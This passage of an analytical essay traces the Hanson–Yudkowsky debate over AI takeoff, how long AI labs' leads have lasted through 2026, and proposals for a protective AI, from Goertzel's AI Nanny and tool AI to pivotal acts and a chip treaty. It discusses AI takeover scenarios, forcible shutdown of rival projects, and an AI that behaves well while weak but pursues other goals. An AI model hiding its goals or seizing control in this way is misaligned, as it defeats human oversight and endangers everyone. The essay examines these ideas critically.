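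Hanson was also less troubled than most people by the prospect that later generations would want different things. When Yudkowsky asked in 2008 what would be good about a future in which almost nobody shared his values, Hanson answered that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. He said it did not seem terrible to him that ems might be only mildly upset at dying because other recent copies of them live on. Someone who takes this view would judge gradual disempowerment largely by whether the people left behind live well, while on Yudkowsky's view it would lose nearly everything of value.

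Some of those who fear disempowerment want to prevent it by distributing AI more widely. In *The Intelligence Curse* (April 2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compared AI to oil, as Kulveit and colleagues had, but concluded that people should get AI that makes them more productive instead of replacing them, own more of it, and strengthen their democracies before they lose their bargaining power. The first of these is the hardest, because giving workers AI isn't enough to keep them competitive if AI alone can do the job more cheaply.

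Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubted that events would reach that point soon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they expected AI to take decades to spread through the economy, and human work to consist more and more of directing and checking AIs. They opposed attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because that would concentrate too much power and let a single failure do more damage. They preferred to make society more resilient, with many defenders using AI. Firms would still be tempted to drop human checks that slowed them down, and Narayanan and Kapoor relied on regulation and legal liability to stop them. That would work as long as voters could get such laws passed and enforced against the firms they depended on.

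## Has any AI project pulled decisively ahead? The record from 2009 to 2026

By October 2026, no AI project had pulled far enough ahead of the others to dictate to them. Hanson had forecast this, but he had also expected people to supply AI's knowledge piece by piece. Instead, AI systems learned most of it themselves, and they improved much sooner than he had thought likely.

### A brain in a box in a basement

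Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky argued for the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. In the transcript printed in his book with Hanson, he described "a brain in a box in a basement", a scenario in which an AI team much like those of the day would find some deep new insights, combine them with others' published work, and build an AI able to reprogram itself. He guessed that about ten major insights were missing, certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred.

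Hanson thought a mind was more like New York City, which is powerful because it contains so many useful things. Somebody could plan a better city in the desert, but few people would move there. He compared the basement team to Captain Nemo, who invents a whole submarine technology on an island with a few companions.

Yudkowsky then pointed out that Hanson's case required not only that a mind need a great deal of content, but also that there be no "master trick" for learning it. An AI with such a trick could take what it wanted from the Internet. He joked that the institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. Hanson replied that secrets leak. A software company that settles in Silicon Valley knows that its employees will leave and take ideas with them, and it accepts this because it gains from people who leave other companies.

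Before the debate, 45 people in the audience favoured the motion and 40 opposed it. Afterwards 32 favoured it, 33 opposed it, and many more were undecided. Hanson claimed a win but added that contrarians usually win such debates.

In "Foom Debate, Again" (2013), Hanson answered a complaint that he was playing "reference class tennis", Yudkowsky's name for arguing from a favourite comparison and refusing to consider others. Hanson said he used farming and industry only as a weak guide. He argued that dozens of things that affect growth had come and gone with very few lasting jumps. He therefore thought an AI's ability to redesign its own mind was unlikely to cause a jump unless research on growth gave some reason to think it special.

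This is a sensible starting point, but it bears mainly on whether growth will jump, and Hanson expected a jump anyway. He needed to show that many people would share in it. His evidence was that gains had been shared more widely after each past jump, a trend based on three cases.

### Cyc and AlphaGo Zero

By 2011 Yudkowsky thought events were gradually falsifying the theory behind Cyc, Lenat's hand-entered store of facts, because it had not taken off as Lenat had hoped. Hanson answered that Cyc might have too little content, or content of the wrong kind or in the wrong format. Lenat worked on Cyc until his death in 2023, nearly forty years after he began, and it never came close to general intelligence.

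The next dispute was about the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Yudkowsky said the progress in Go confirmed his predictions. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that a small, secretive team can sometimes greatly improve one product, but that such large improvements are rare and most value comes from many small ones.

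In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had studied no human games. It started with only the rules and became stronger than any person after playing against itself for three days. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, pointed out that it had discarded centuries of human knowledge of the game and played better as a result. Its design was also simpler than its predecessor's, with one neural network instead of two, and DeepMind had not needed to buy parts from a market of specialist suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far surpassing them all, without any program rewriting itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

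Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He thought a system with abilities as broad as the whole economy's would still need a very complicated combination of tools. Go is a poor test of that claim because it has few rules and a program can practise against itself without limit. Yudkowsky acknowledged this but observed that people had taken centuries to learn what the program learned in three days.

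By DeepMind's account, the program played 4.9 million games against itself in those three days, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, a single machine would have needed about twelve years. DeepMind finished so quickly because it could use a very large number of Google's computers at once.

DeepMind's lead did not last either. Yudkowsky had written that if nobody else could build an AlphaGo Zero, the reason must be Google's special chips, DeepMind's expertise or both. In May 2018, about seven months after the announcement, Facebook released its own version, which had already beaten top professionals. Hanson would have expected such quick copying, though Yudkowsky was right that DeepMind's design needed very little human knowledge.

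### Language models surprised both of them

In 2020 OpenAI trained a language model called GPT-3 on about 300 billion fragments of text, most of them from the Internet. It was trained only to predict the next fragment, but afterwards it could translate, answer questions and write simple programs, although nobody had designed it to do any of this. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo thought that much of what Yudkowsky had written about AlphaGo Zero was also true of GPT-3 and its predecessor, because a standard design with plenty of computing power had beaten all sorts of specialized programs.

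In September 2021 Yudkowsky conceded that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had become general faster and earlier than his arguments to Hanson had implied. He took this to mean that the truth lay even further from Hanson's position than his own did. But it also undermined part of his 2008 case, which had relied on self-improvement to explain how an AI could gain ability so fast. He now thought that researchers might reach or pass human ability just by making their systems bigger, and that AI could perhaps stay at that level for a while before any foom began.

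Hanson gave his own assessment in *Foom Update*, published on Overcoming Bias in May 2022. He wrote that the new systems combined fairly simple designs with enormous amounts of data and performed impressively on a wide range of tasks. He accepted that architecture substantially influenced how well they worked, though perhaps no more than in earlier AI. But he said they had done "basically zero" self-improvement, and the best were not much better than the second and third best. He called all of this weak evidence because he still thought very advanced AI was a long way off.

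That last judgement now looks wrong. Bergal (2019), who had interviewed Hanson for the research group AI Impacts, reported that he thought human-level AI was a century or perhaps several centuries away. His long timelines also influenced his advice. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that it was too early to put much effort into AI risks because people would understand the problem better later. Anyone who followed that advice in 2019 would have had far less time left than Hanson expected.

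Both men were partly right about how knowledge gets into a machine. Hanson was wrong to expect much from facts entered by hand. But language models depend on an immense quantity of material that people wrote, whereas the AI in the basement might have started out knowing almost nothing and worked out the rest for itself. In 2011 Hanson had said that machines would somehow have to inherit what is in human heads, and that superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to vast content and computing power. This describes GPT-3 much better than AlphaGo Zero.

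Yudkowsky can answer that the content followed with little extra work once researchers had a good general method of learning. Predicting text is close to the master trick he said Hanson needed to rule out, and he was right that such a trick might exist. But he also needed one team to have it while the others did not. Instead, Google researchers published the transformer, the design on which GPT-3 is based, in 2017, and every major laboratory soon used some version of it.

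### General models in a divided industry

Hanson returned to the subject in February 2019 in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, on Overcoming Bias. He compared the fear of one all-powerful AI to the prediction by Marx and Engels that capitalism would end with a few giant firms running everything. According to economists, firms tend to do better making something themselves than buying it when the work needs close coordination, or when it is hard to write a useful contract with an outsider. Otherwise smaller firms are usually more efficient, and Hanson saw no reason why AI should be an exception.

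He was discussing a report by Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of many separate services, such as interpreting requests, suggesting designs and testing products. Each would be too narrow to take over the world, and separate firms would often supply them. Even the work of improving AI would be a set of services, so no single system would need to improve itself. Hanson observed that Drexler's claim was about dividing tasks into small pieces, while his own was that innovation comes in small pieces.

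Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that in deep learning, a system trained as a whole usually performs better than one that engineers assemble from parts. He therefore expected a single general agent to outperform a collection of services at most tasks once someone could build one. Hanson thought critics like Shah were repeating a beginner's mistake by overestimating how easily people can build large systems without much internal structure.

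Shah's view has held up better for the models themselves. One language model now translates, writes programs and answers medical questions, which used to be jobs for different programs, although such models do pass some work to search engines and other tools, as Drexler's view would favor. Hanson's view has held up better for the industry, in which several firms sell models of this kind and none has absorbed the rest. But this arrangement is less reassuring than Drexler's, since today's competing AIs are broad and he expected people to be safe because each AI was narrow.

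### What it cost to stay in front

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky said he was not very afraid of governments building AI, because he did not think the way to do it was to "throw warm computers at the problem". He thought it took good researchers with a good method and the freedom to pursue distant goals. Four days later, Hanson listed his reasons for doubting the basement story, including that most AI successes come when computers get cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously.

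Hanson was much closer to the truth. In 2008 Yudkowsky treated $100 million as a sum that might pay for an entire focused project, including the work of making the AI Friendly. In 2023 Sam Altman said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had cost more than $100 million to train. A year later Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that models then in training cost about $1 billion.

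The companies that spend this money are also far from self-sufficient. Most of the chips they train on come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which use machines from the Dutch firm ASML. ASML buys its mirrors and lenses from Zeiss in Germany. An AI company that cut itself off from the rest of the world would soon be unable to get new chips. This supports Hanson's argument in "Dreams of Autarky". No small, isolated team has built a leading system, and nobody has shown how one could.

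The same costs should worry decentralists, however, because only a handful of firms, nearly all American or Chinese, can afford to train a frontier model. Hanson's own list of factors implies that having fewer competitors allows a wider gap between first and second place. A small group of firms can also reach a private agreement more easily, and a government can more easily take control of them. Events have refuted the idea that a small team in a basement could pull ahead, but the industry is far more concentrated than the one Altman and Musk described when they founded OpenAI.

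### How long does a lead last?

GPT-4 had no clear equal for most of a year after its release in March 2023. Leads since then have been much shorter. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into a single index of AI ability, counted 17 changes in the lead between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

Edwards and Emberson (May 2026) put models that anyone can download about four months behind the best. In one well-known case, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, in September 2024 and hid most of the reasoning from users so that rivals could not copy it. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download, along with an account of how it was trained. R1 did about as well as o1 on many of the same tests.

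Ideas have also spread, as Hanson predicted in 2011. Former OpenAI employees, some of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021, and it became one of OpenAI's main competitors. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky had doubted that any industry shared its discoveries among insiders while keeping them from outsiders. Hanson's argument did not depend on this, because employees who change jobs and companies that study one another's products spread enough ideas on their own.

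Being slightly ahead doesn't bring in all the customers either. Yudkowsky mentioned Shulman's argument that whoever could run ems (emulated human brains) 10 per cent faster would soon control the whole market. Hanson replied that products can be better in many different ways, and that it is hard to be better in all of them. Yudkowsky agreed that this holds in real markets, but only because they are inefficient. He cited a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the worst still took ten years to go out of business.

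A ranking shows who is in front but not by how much, and an outside institute can only compare models it can test. If a company kept its best model to itself and used it for research, as Shulman thought a leader might do with ems, it could fall in the public rankings while pulling ahead. Companies also usually test a new model for weeks or months before releasing it, so the true lead at any moment may be larger or smaller than the published one.

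Hanson can reasonably read the figures as support for his list of things that narrow a lead, especially leaks and shared designs. Yudkowsky can reply that they come from an industry that has not yet reached one of the cliffs he predicted. His 2008 forecast was about an AI that could do the work of its own designers, and a race among weaker systems tests only part of it. The absence of a cliff so far is therefore weak evidence against his forecast, just as the world economy's continued growth of about 3 per cent a year is weak evidence against the great acceleration that Hanson predicted.

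### When AI does the research

In September 2026 Anthropic published the most direct evidence so far on self-improvement. It estimated that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

Both findings come from Anthropic, which decided what counted as leading and used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders cannot easily check the 26 per cent. Because it sells Claude, Anthropic also has a commercial reason to report a high figure. It has less reason to play down how much faster its research has become, which makes the second finding somewhat easier to believe. But AI developers also want to reassure governments, which gives them some reason to understate the speedup.

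The two findings are compatible, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose an AI does part of a project instantly while people do the rest at their usual speed. If the AI does 26 per cent of the work, the project finishes about 1.35 times as fast. The AI must do half the work to double the speed, and 90 per cent to make the project ten times as fast. Going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies the speed by ten again. These figures overstate the speedup, since the AI does take time and people must check its work. Still, they suggest that progress could speed up rather little for a long time and then a great deal as the last human tasks disappear.

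Research also needs experiments, and those need chips. If a hundred AIs doing research share computers that can run only ten experiments at once, most will have to wait. They may choose better experiments than people would, but they cannot get unlimited results from the same machines.

Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) concluded that the feedback loops in AI development were not yet self-sustaining. In the terms Yudkowsky borrowed from nuclear reactors, *k* is still below 1. Each improvement helps people and AIs make others, but the effect would fade if people stopped supplying ideas, money and new chips. A reader commenting on Hanson's 2022 post proposed the name "human-assisted FOOM" for this kind of progress, in which better tools make it easier for people to build better AI. The name fairly describes what laboratories have reported since. Such progress is also close to what Engelbart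 hoped for, though the tools now do a growing part of the thinking.

Hanson was right that the systems of 2022 had not improved themselves, but that claim now needs qualification. As Yudkowsky predicted, AI has started to contribute to its own design. He did not expect this to happen while hundreds of millions of people were already using AI, or while several companies were at nearly the same stage.

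### What seven weeks could be worth

A short lead matters little today because progress is slow compared with the time it takes to catch up. That may change if AI comes to do most of the research. The example below assumes that a rival follows the same path as the leader, a fixed time behind, and that both double in ability at the same steady rate. The doubling times are invented.

| Ability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a lead of seven weeks | With a lead of four months |
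|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Month | 3 times | 16 times |
| Week | 128 times | About 170,000 times |

The same seven weeks could therefore be trivial or overwhelming. Someone in the Jane Street audience asked about this in 2011. In one of their few clear agreements that evening, Hanson and Yudkowsky both accepted that a faster rise from below human ability to far above it makes a single winner more likely, if everything else continues at the same speed.

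Hanson's defence depends on that condition. If ability doubles every month instead of every year, and rivals also learn twelve times as fast, a lag of four months shrinks to about ten days, and the leader is still only 1.3 times as capable as its rivals. Rivals probably would catch up faster in some ways, because their AIs could study the leader's products and learn to imitate them.

Other kinds might become slower. Human researchers resign, talk at conferences and start companies, but an AI researcher belongs to the laboratory that runs it and cannot take a job elsewhere. As AIs replace people, fewer people will know how the best systems work. A leader that no longer needed the income could also stop selling its models, so rivals could no longer study them. On the other hand, a thief who copies an AI researcher gets everything the laboratory knows at once, while a departing employee takes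 only part of it.

Stealing a perfect copy of the leader's model would not make a rival equal if the leader had many more computers. With a tenth as many chips, the rival could run only about a tenth as many copies of the model to do research, and it would immediately start to fall behind again.

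## How the protective plan was restated, from a ruling AI to a single act to a treaty

Advocates of a protective AI revised their plan repeatedly between 2001 and 2025. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to take charge of all the matter in the solar system. He and others then proposed smaller protectors, which differed in how much power they would use, who would hold it, how long it would last and what it would leave to everyone else. In 2025 he asked governments to sign a treaty banning the development of superintelligent AI.

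### A guardian with a fixed term

Ben Goertzel had joined in the argument between Hibbard and Yudkowsky in 2003 and later worked as SIAI's director of research. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed an AI that would guard humanity for up to 200 years while people worked out how to make a more powerful one safely. The "AI Nanny" would be more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people are more intelligent than apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and control of a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include these:

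- It must avoid changing its goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence.
- It must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- It must help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of common goods.
- It must prevent any technology that would stop it from pursuing its other goals.
- It must avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand.
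- It must listen to thoughtful people who suspect that it has misunderstood its goals.

The Nanny would have nearly as much power over people as a Sysop, but Goertzel limited its term. He compared it to a human nanny, who leaves once the children have grown up, though his Nanny would hand control to another AI rather than to people. He was also willing to restart it for another couple of centuries if people had not solved the hard problems by the end of its term. His 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, even allowed for a Nanny that would hold back the Singularity (runaway progress by machines far beyond human ability) forever.

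Goertzel reasoned that nobody could stop technology from advancing, that small groups would be able to do more and more damage with it, and that people would become less able to watch for this. He chose the kind of guardian he wanted because he thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that reliably brought about a good Singularity, and that a permanent or very long restraint on technology would be undesirable. He liked the idea of Yudkowsky's Friendly AI but wrote that "nobody has any idea how to do such a thing".

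He answered the complaints he had heard in about a year of discussing the Nanny. He more or less accepted that it would require a world government. Either one group would install it without asking anyone, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more than they did. He told people who called it odious that government is odious too, and asked for a less odious alternative that was still realistic. He answered only "Oops" to the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

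Others worried that the builders would secretly program the Nanny to obey them. Goertzel thought the builders had a good reason not to, because anyone who suspected it would probably capture and torture them to get the password. But honest developers would face the same danger if they were suspected, so this is another way a project could provoke attacks from people who cannot check its intentions. His better suggestion was that an open, international and democratic project would make a secret override less likely.

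Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked at SIAI, suggested that making the Nanny safe would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI, according to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*. Goertzel had already answered a stronger form of this complaint. He argued that the hardest part of Friendly AI is keeping an AI's goals intact while it makes itself vastly more intelligent, and that the Nanny would not improve itself that way. Even without that problem, the Nanny would still have to predict what a strong majority "would oppose", much as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) requires predicting people's wishes.

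### Tools in place of agents

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend donating to SIAI. He asked readers to suppose that the institute had built an enormously powerful AI, had a formal argument that the AI's goals were Friendly, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people to check the argument. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the institute switched the AI on.

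Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. His main reason was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can try them out and correct them. He quoted Wei Dai, who had compared the task with proving that a code is secure. Cryptographers have practised such proofs for decades, yet some proofs are still wrong, and others are sound but use a definition of security that leaves something out. Karnofsky added that the AI might have good goals but a false picture of the world, which nobody would notice until the AI had already changed a great deal.

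He preferred what he called a tool. He pictured an AI as working in two steps:

1. It calculates which action would score highest on some measure, given the data it has.
2. It either carries out that action, in which case it is an agent, or shows people the result and the reasons for it, in which case it is a tool.

Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it ranks the routes and the driver chooses one. Karnofsky thought nearly all software worked this way and that advanced AI probably would too. People could use a tool to study the safety problem, and could test proposed goals on a small scale before giving them to an agent. He complained that SIAI had assumed advanced AI would be an agent. He concluded that SIAI's work, if it had any effect, would make extinction more likely.

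Under this proposal nobody holds special power, and the person using the tool makes every decision to act. But nobody could judge a ten-thousand-page plan for a new industry at a glance, as a driver judges a route. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom added that a very powerful search for solutions may find one that satisfies the request in a way nobody intended. By 2026 AI companies had also gone beyond tools and were selling agents that write and run programs by themselves, because customers will pay more for finished work than for advice.

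Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He thought anyone so reckless would also ignore Friendliness theory, so the remedy was security to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That is a good point against a research programme that only produces theory. However, somebody would have to provide this security in every country, and Karnofsky did not say who. SIAI wanted a protective AI precisely because it thought nobody else could do it.

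His third objection was close to Hanson's. He argued that SIAI's work mattered only if there was a sudden jump to AI far beyond people in every respect, and he thought nobody had made a public case for expecting one. He expected narrower programs to change the world so much first that any earlier theory of Friendliness would be useless. Yudkowsky had in fact argued at length for a jump in 2008, but had not convinced Hanson. Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, read a draft and replied that the complaints were generally either correct, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered in writing.

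A year later Muehlhauser reported that he and Yudkowsky had compromised on a new mission statement. The institute would try to ensure that smarter-than-human AI had a good effect, and would build such an AI itself only "as necessary". Muehlhauser hoped the institute would not need to build one.

### Bostrom on winning and sharing

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much larger audience. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination. A project with such a lead could use it to form a singleton.

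Whether any project gains a decisive lead depends mostly on how long the takeoff lasts and how far apart the projects are. Bostrom found that in earlier races for strategic technologies, the second country typically followed within a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union. If an AI takes days to go from human ability to far beyond it, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it takes months or years, he thought either one project or several could be in takeoff at a time. If it takes decades, many projects will be in takeoff at once.

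Bostrom treated a single winner as one possibility and gave a chapter to multipolar outcomes. He did not find them reassuring, because wages could fall below what people need to live on, and one power could still win later, when the technology was more advanced.

Bostrom proposed that whoever built the AI should follow a "common good principle", under which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He hoped that projects would commit to it early, while nobody knew who would win. He also favoured broad collaboration, because it would reduce the pressure to rush and skimp on safety, make violent conflict between developers less likely, and spread the gains more fairly. A company could begin by promising to give away nearly all its profits above a very large sum, such as a trillion dollars a year. If it made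 11 trillion and divided the extra 10 trillion among eight billion people, each would get 1,250 dollars.

The principle is clearer about sharing the benefits than about sharing control. Someone who receives 1,250 dollars gets no vote on what the AI does next, which is what Hibbard had asked for. The principle also relies on a winner to keep a promise that nobody can enforce any longer. Collaboration, which Bostrom prefers, helps with both problems because partners who join early can insist on a say and watch one another. It helps only if they keep real control over the AI as it grows.

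### One act, and then stop

In the mid-2010s Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material for Arbital, a reference website he had helped start. He used Bostrom's terms for two kinds of AI. A "sovereign" pursues long-term goals on its own judgement, as an AI carrying out CEV would. A "genie" follows people's orders one at a time. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* recommends the second kind, given orders it can complete with limited effort. For example, an AI told to paint one car pink should stop once it has done so, rather than try to make sure the car is as pink as possible.

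The article gives several reasons why such an AI might be easier to make safe:

- It can ask its users questions before and during a task.
- Its builders can restrict its abilities to what the tasks require, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could.
- Each task ends, so it affects a limited region for a limited time.
- Describing one task safely may be simpler than describing everything people value.

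Yudkowsky thought these advantages might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". In the article's discussion, he gave a more than 50 per cent chance that a sovereign is much harder to build. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought that asking people about every important decision would soon become impractical. He argued that an AI able to carry out orders safely would need to predict its users well anyway, so it might as well act on predictions of what they would say. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can make a burrito without knowing what people would think about the effect of AI burritos on society.

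The orders would have to include a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. It reuses Yudkowsky's deck of cards, with black aces now standing for disastrous superintelligences and red aces for good ones. Cards are dealt until an ace appears. Raising the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent is pivotal, but raising the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent or slowing the dealer by 1 per cent is not.

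In one example, an AI builds a device that scans human brains, and its operators use the device to copy fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal. Each week would give the copies about 190 years to work on AI safety. Another example is preventing hostile superintelligences from arising, preferably only for a while and without too much damage. A world government that closely monitored dangerous technology would be a borderline case. The idea stayed obscure for some years. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, people began to discuss it around 2020, and discussed it much more after MIRI published a set of conversations in 2021.

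A pivotal act imposes much less on other people than a Sysop would. The AI does not have to decide what humanity should become, and after the act everyone can go on living as before, except that nobody can build a dangerous AI. But the people giving the orders have more power than under the older plan. Arbital acknowledges this "moral hazard". The users of a genie could be tempted to favour themselves every time they used it, whereas the makers of a sovereign could be tempted mainly while building it.

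In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He would now accept any method that let a powerful AI carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He no longer asked for an AI with exactly the right values, or even for one certain to be safe. He wrote that CEV was out of reach for a first attempt because it was too complicated to teach an AI without practice.

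His example of a sufficiently powerful act was to "burn all GPUs", the chips that AI developers use. He said he meant this as a rough indication of the power required, not as his actual plan. In his view, anything much weaker would leave some other project free to destroy the world within months or about a year.

Even this would probably not be a single act. Chip factories can make more chips, and if the AI destroyed the factories too, people could rebuild them. Somebody would have to repeat the act or keep watch over the world's chip factories until the danger had passed, and keeping such a watch would be a government of sorts, however narrow its purpose.

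### Does planning the act make the danger worse?

Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI safety researcher who had once worked at MIRI, objected to the plan in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022). The objection concerned a laboratory that intends to use its AI to shut down all other AI projects by force. It might hack their computers, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, run propaganda campaigns against them, or demonstrate a weapon and demand that they stop. Critch thought the intention alone would cause trouble for years before the laboratory had such an AI.

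The laboratory would have to hire people willing to attack other companies. Such people would distrust outsiders, who would then not want to work with them. As the staff grew, they would start to suspect one another of disloyalty. They would also feel pressure to use the AI as soon as it worked, before anyone could stop them. Former employees would carry news of the plan to rival laboratories, whose staff might then fear for their own safety, take more risks and race harder. In a second post, Critch added that the laboratory's head would also have reason to worry, because a developer who will break into other companies for the greater good may also slip out with a copy of the AI and use it against an employer.

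Critch also argued that the danger from careless AI projects did not mean the first careful laboratory should be the one to stop them. He agreed that AI could kill everyone, and that one of those projects probably would if the world let them continue. But long before the careful laboratory had an AI capable of a pivotal act, it would have systems that could surprise influential people who had doubted the danger, and those people could help regulate the other projects. Critch wanted humanity to have some way of disabling AI hardware in an emergency, but he did not want AI laboratories to build or control it.

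Critch's argument resembles Hanson's from 2008, that announcing such a plan looks like an act of war, but Critch also considered the harm within the laboratory. He cited no cases and based his predictions on how organizations generally behave. He thought the leading laboratories did not share the philosophy he was attacking, so their behavior could not test those predictions.

In June 2022, Critch suggested an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. The world might still need a drastic change, but many institutions could each make part of it. He imagined an "AI immune system", in which the whole Internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can disable any computer that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if different companies and states designed the devices and installed them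 in their own territory. Such a process would change the world piece by piece and alarm fewer people, though Critch did not promise it would succeed.

Yudkowsky asked how the "world global dictatorship running the electromagnetic pulse emitters" would monitor every computer, what it would do to countries that refused, and how anyone could be sure it would stay friendly to its citizens. He wrote that he had chosen the phrase about burning GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary". Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vaguer. Another reader asked what would happen if the device was in the United States and the rogue AI in China or Russia.

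Many states can share the work of building the network, but somebody must still decide what counts as a rogue AI. If each state decides for itself, a careless one can shelter an AI that kills everyone. If they all obey one authority, that authority is close to being a singleton. Critch could answer that the states might set up the authority by agreement and keep the power to change it, which nobody could do after a pivotal act by a private company.

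One reply to *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* separated two meanings of "safer". A laboratory that refuses to attempt a pivotal act is less likely to cause a catastrophe itself, but a catastrophe may still be more likely overall. For example, an attempt might have a 20 per cent chance of destroying the world and otherwise make it safe, while a laboratory that holds back might have a 5 per cent chance of destroying it by accident. Holding back also leaves the danger from everybody else, which could bring the total risk above 20 per cent.

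| Chance that another project destroys the world if this one holds back | Total risk if it makes the attempt | Total risk if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 14.5% |
| 60% | 20% | 62% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why people who think disaster is nearly certain favor pivotal acts much more than others do. They also leave out Critch's main point, that the risk rises before any attempt if the laboratory's intentions make its rivals race, and that many laboratories may form such intentions for each one that gets the chance to act.

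The same reply objected to treating pivotal acts as something only a villain would discuss. It argued that if one proved necessary, people who had thought about it for decades would do better than people who rushed into it at the last minute. It also suggested a less destructive act, running thousands of fast copies of the best human thinkers, who could follow AI progress everywhere and intervene only where necessary. This would spare other people's property but subject them to far more surveillance. Another correspondent thought that looking for one decisive act led people to overlook many small changes that might together be enough. He or she put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2 to 5 per cent.

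Readers of Critch's first post disagreed about which plan was more practical. One thought a single team was far more likely to succeed than a group of institutions, even with all the problems Critch had listed. Another did not see what the team would do after melting the GPUs, when every government on Earth would regard it as an enemy. To survive, the team would need an AI able to hold off all of them. A plan limited to a single act may therefore require an AI nearly as powerful as the ruling AI it was meant to replace.

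### Asking governments to stop everyone

In January 2024 MIRI announced that its first priority was now to persuade the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It would continue some technical research, but had become more pessimistic that it would produce results in time. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, argued for the halt to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025).

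They argued that developers cannot choose what an AI will want. Evolution shaped humans to have children, yet people invented contraception and some take vows of celibacy. Similarly, training an AI to please its users may produce one that behaves well while it is weak but wants something else. A careful team would therefore fail like any other, and the title was meant to include Yudkowsky's friends as well as his opponents.

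Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an international authority to monitor every large collection of advanced chips. They suggested a safe limit of about eight of the best GPUs of 2024, whereas a leading company trains its models on tens of thousands. They also wanted to stop people from publishing ways to make AI more efficient, since better methods would eventually let somebody build a dangerous AI with only a few chips. If a country refused to comply and kept building, they thought the others should be ready to sabotage or bomb its data centres, even if it had nuclear weapons. The halt would last until people understood the problem far better, and they hoped that making humans more intelligent would help.

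Under the treaty, governments hold the power and no AI protects anyone. Ordinary people keep their computers and the AI they already have, and any country can still try to persuade the others to change the rules. The treaty gave Yudkowsky his own answer to the challenge he had set Hibbard in 2003, with inspectors and chip controls much like those in Hibbard's draft.

In 2008 he had doubted that governments could contain AI. The enormous data centres of the 2020s made a treaty more practical, since inspectors can find a building that uses as much electricity as a city. But if better methods reduce the hardware needed, inspectors will have to search many more places and the authority will need greater powers. Caplan's fear that a body set up to prevent catastrophe will turn into a world tyranny therefore becomes more relevant the longer the halt lasts.

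Amodei, of Anthropic, asked for less in "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators unilaterally. Under his plan, rival developers would keep building more capable AI at a speed they had agreed on.

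### The versions side by side

The last column gives an objection that each version might answer, whether or not its author had that objection in mind.

| Version | Power, and who holds it | How long it lasts | What others keep | Objection it might answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny (2011) | Worldwide surveillance and robots, held by an AI | 200 years, renewable | Daily life and research, under supervision | Permanent rule would make society stagnate |
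| Tool AI (2012) | Advice, held by each user | No set term | Every decision to act | The plan stakes everything on one untested design |
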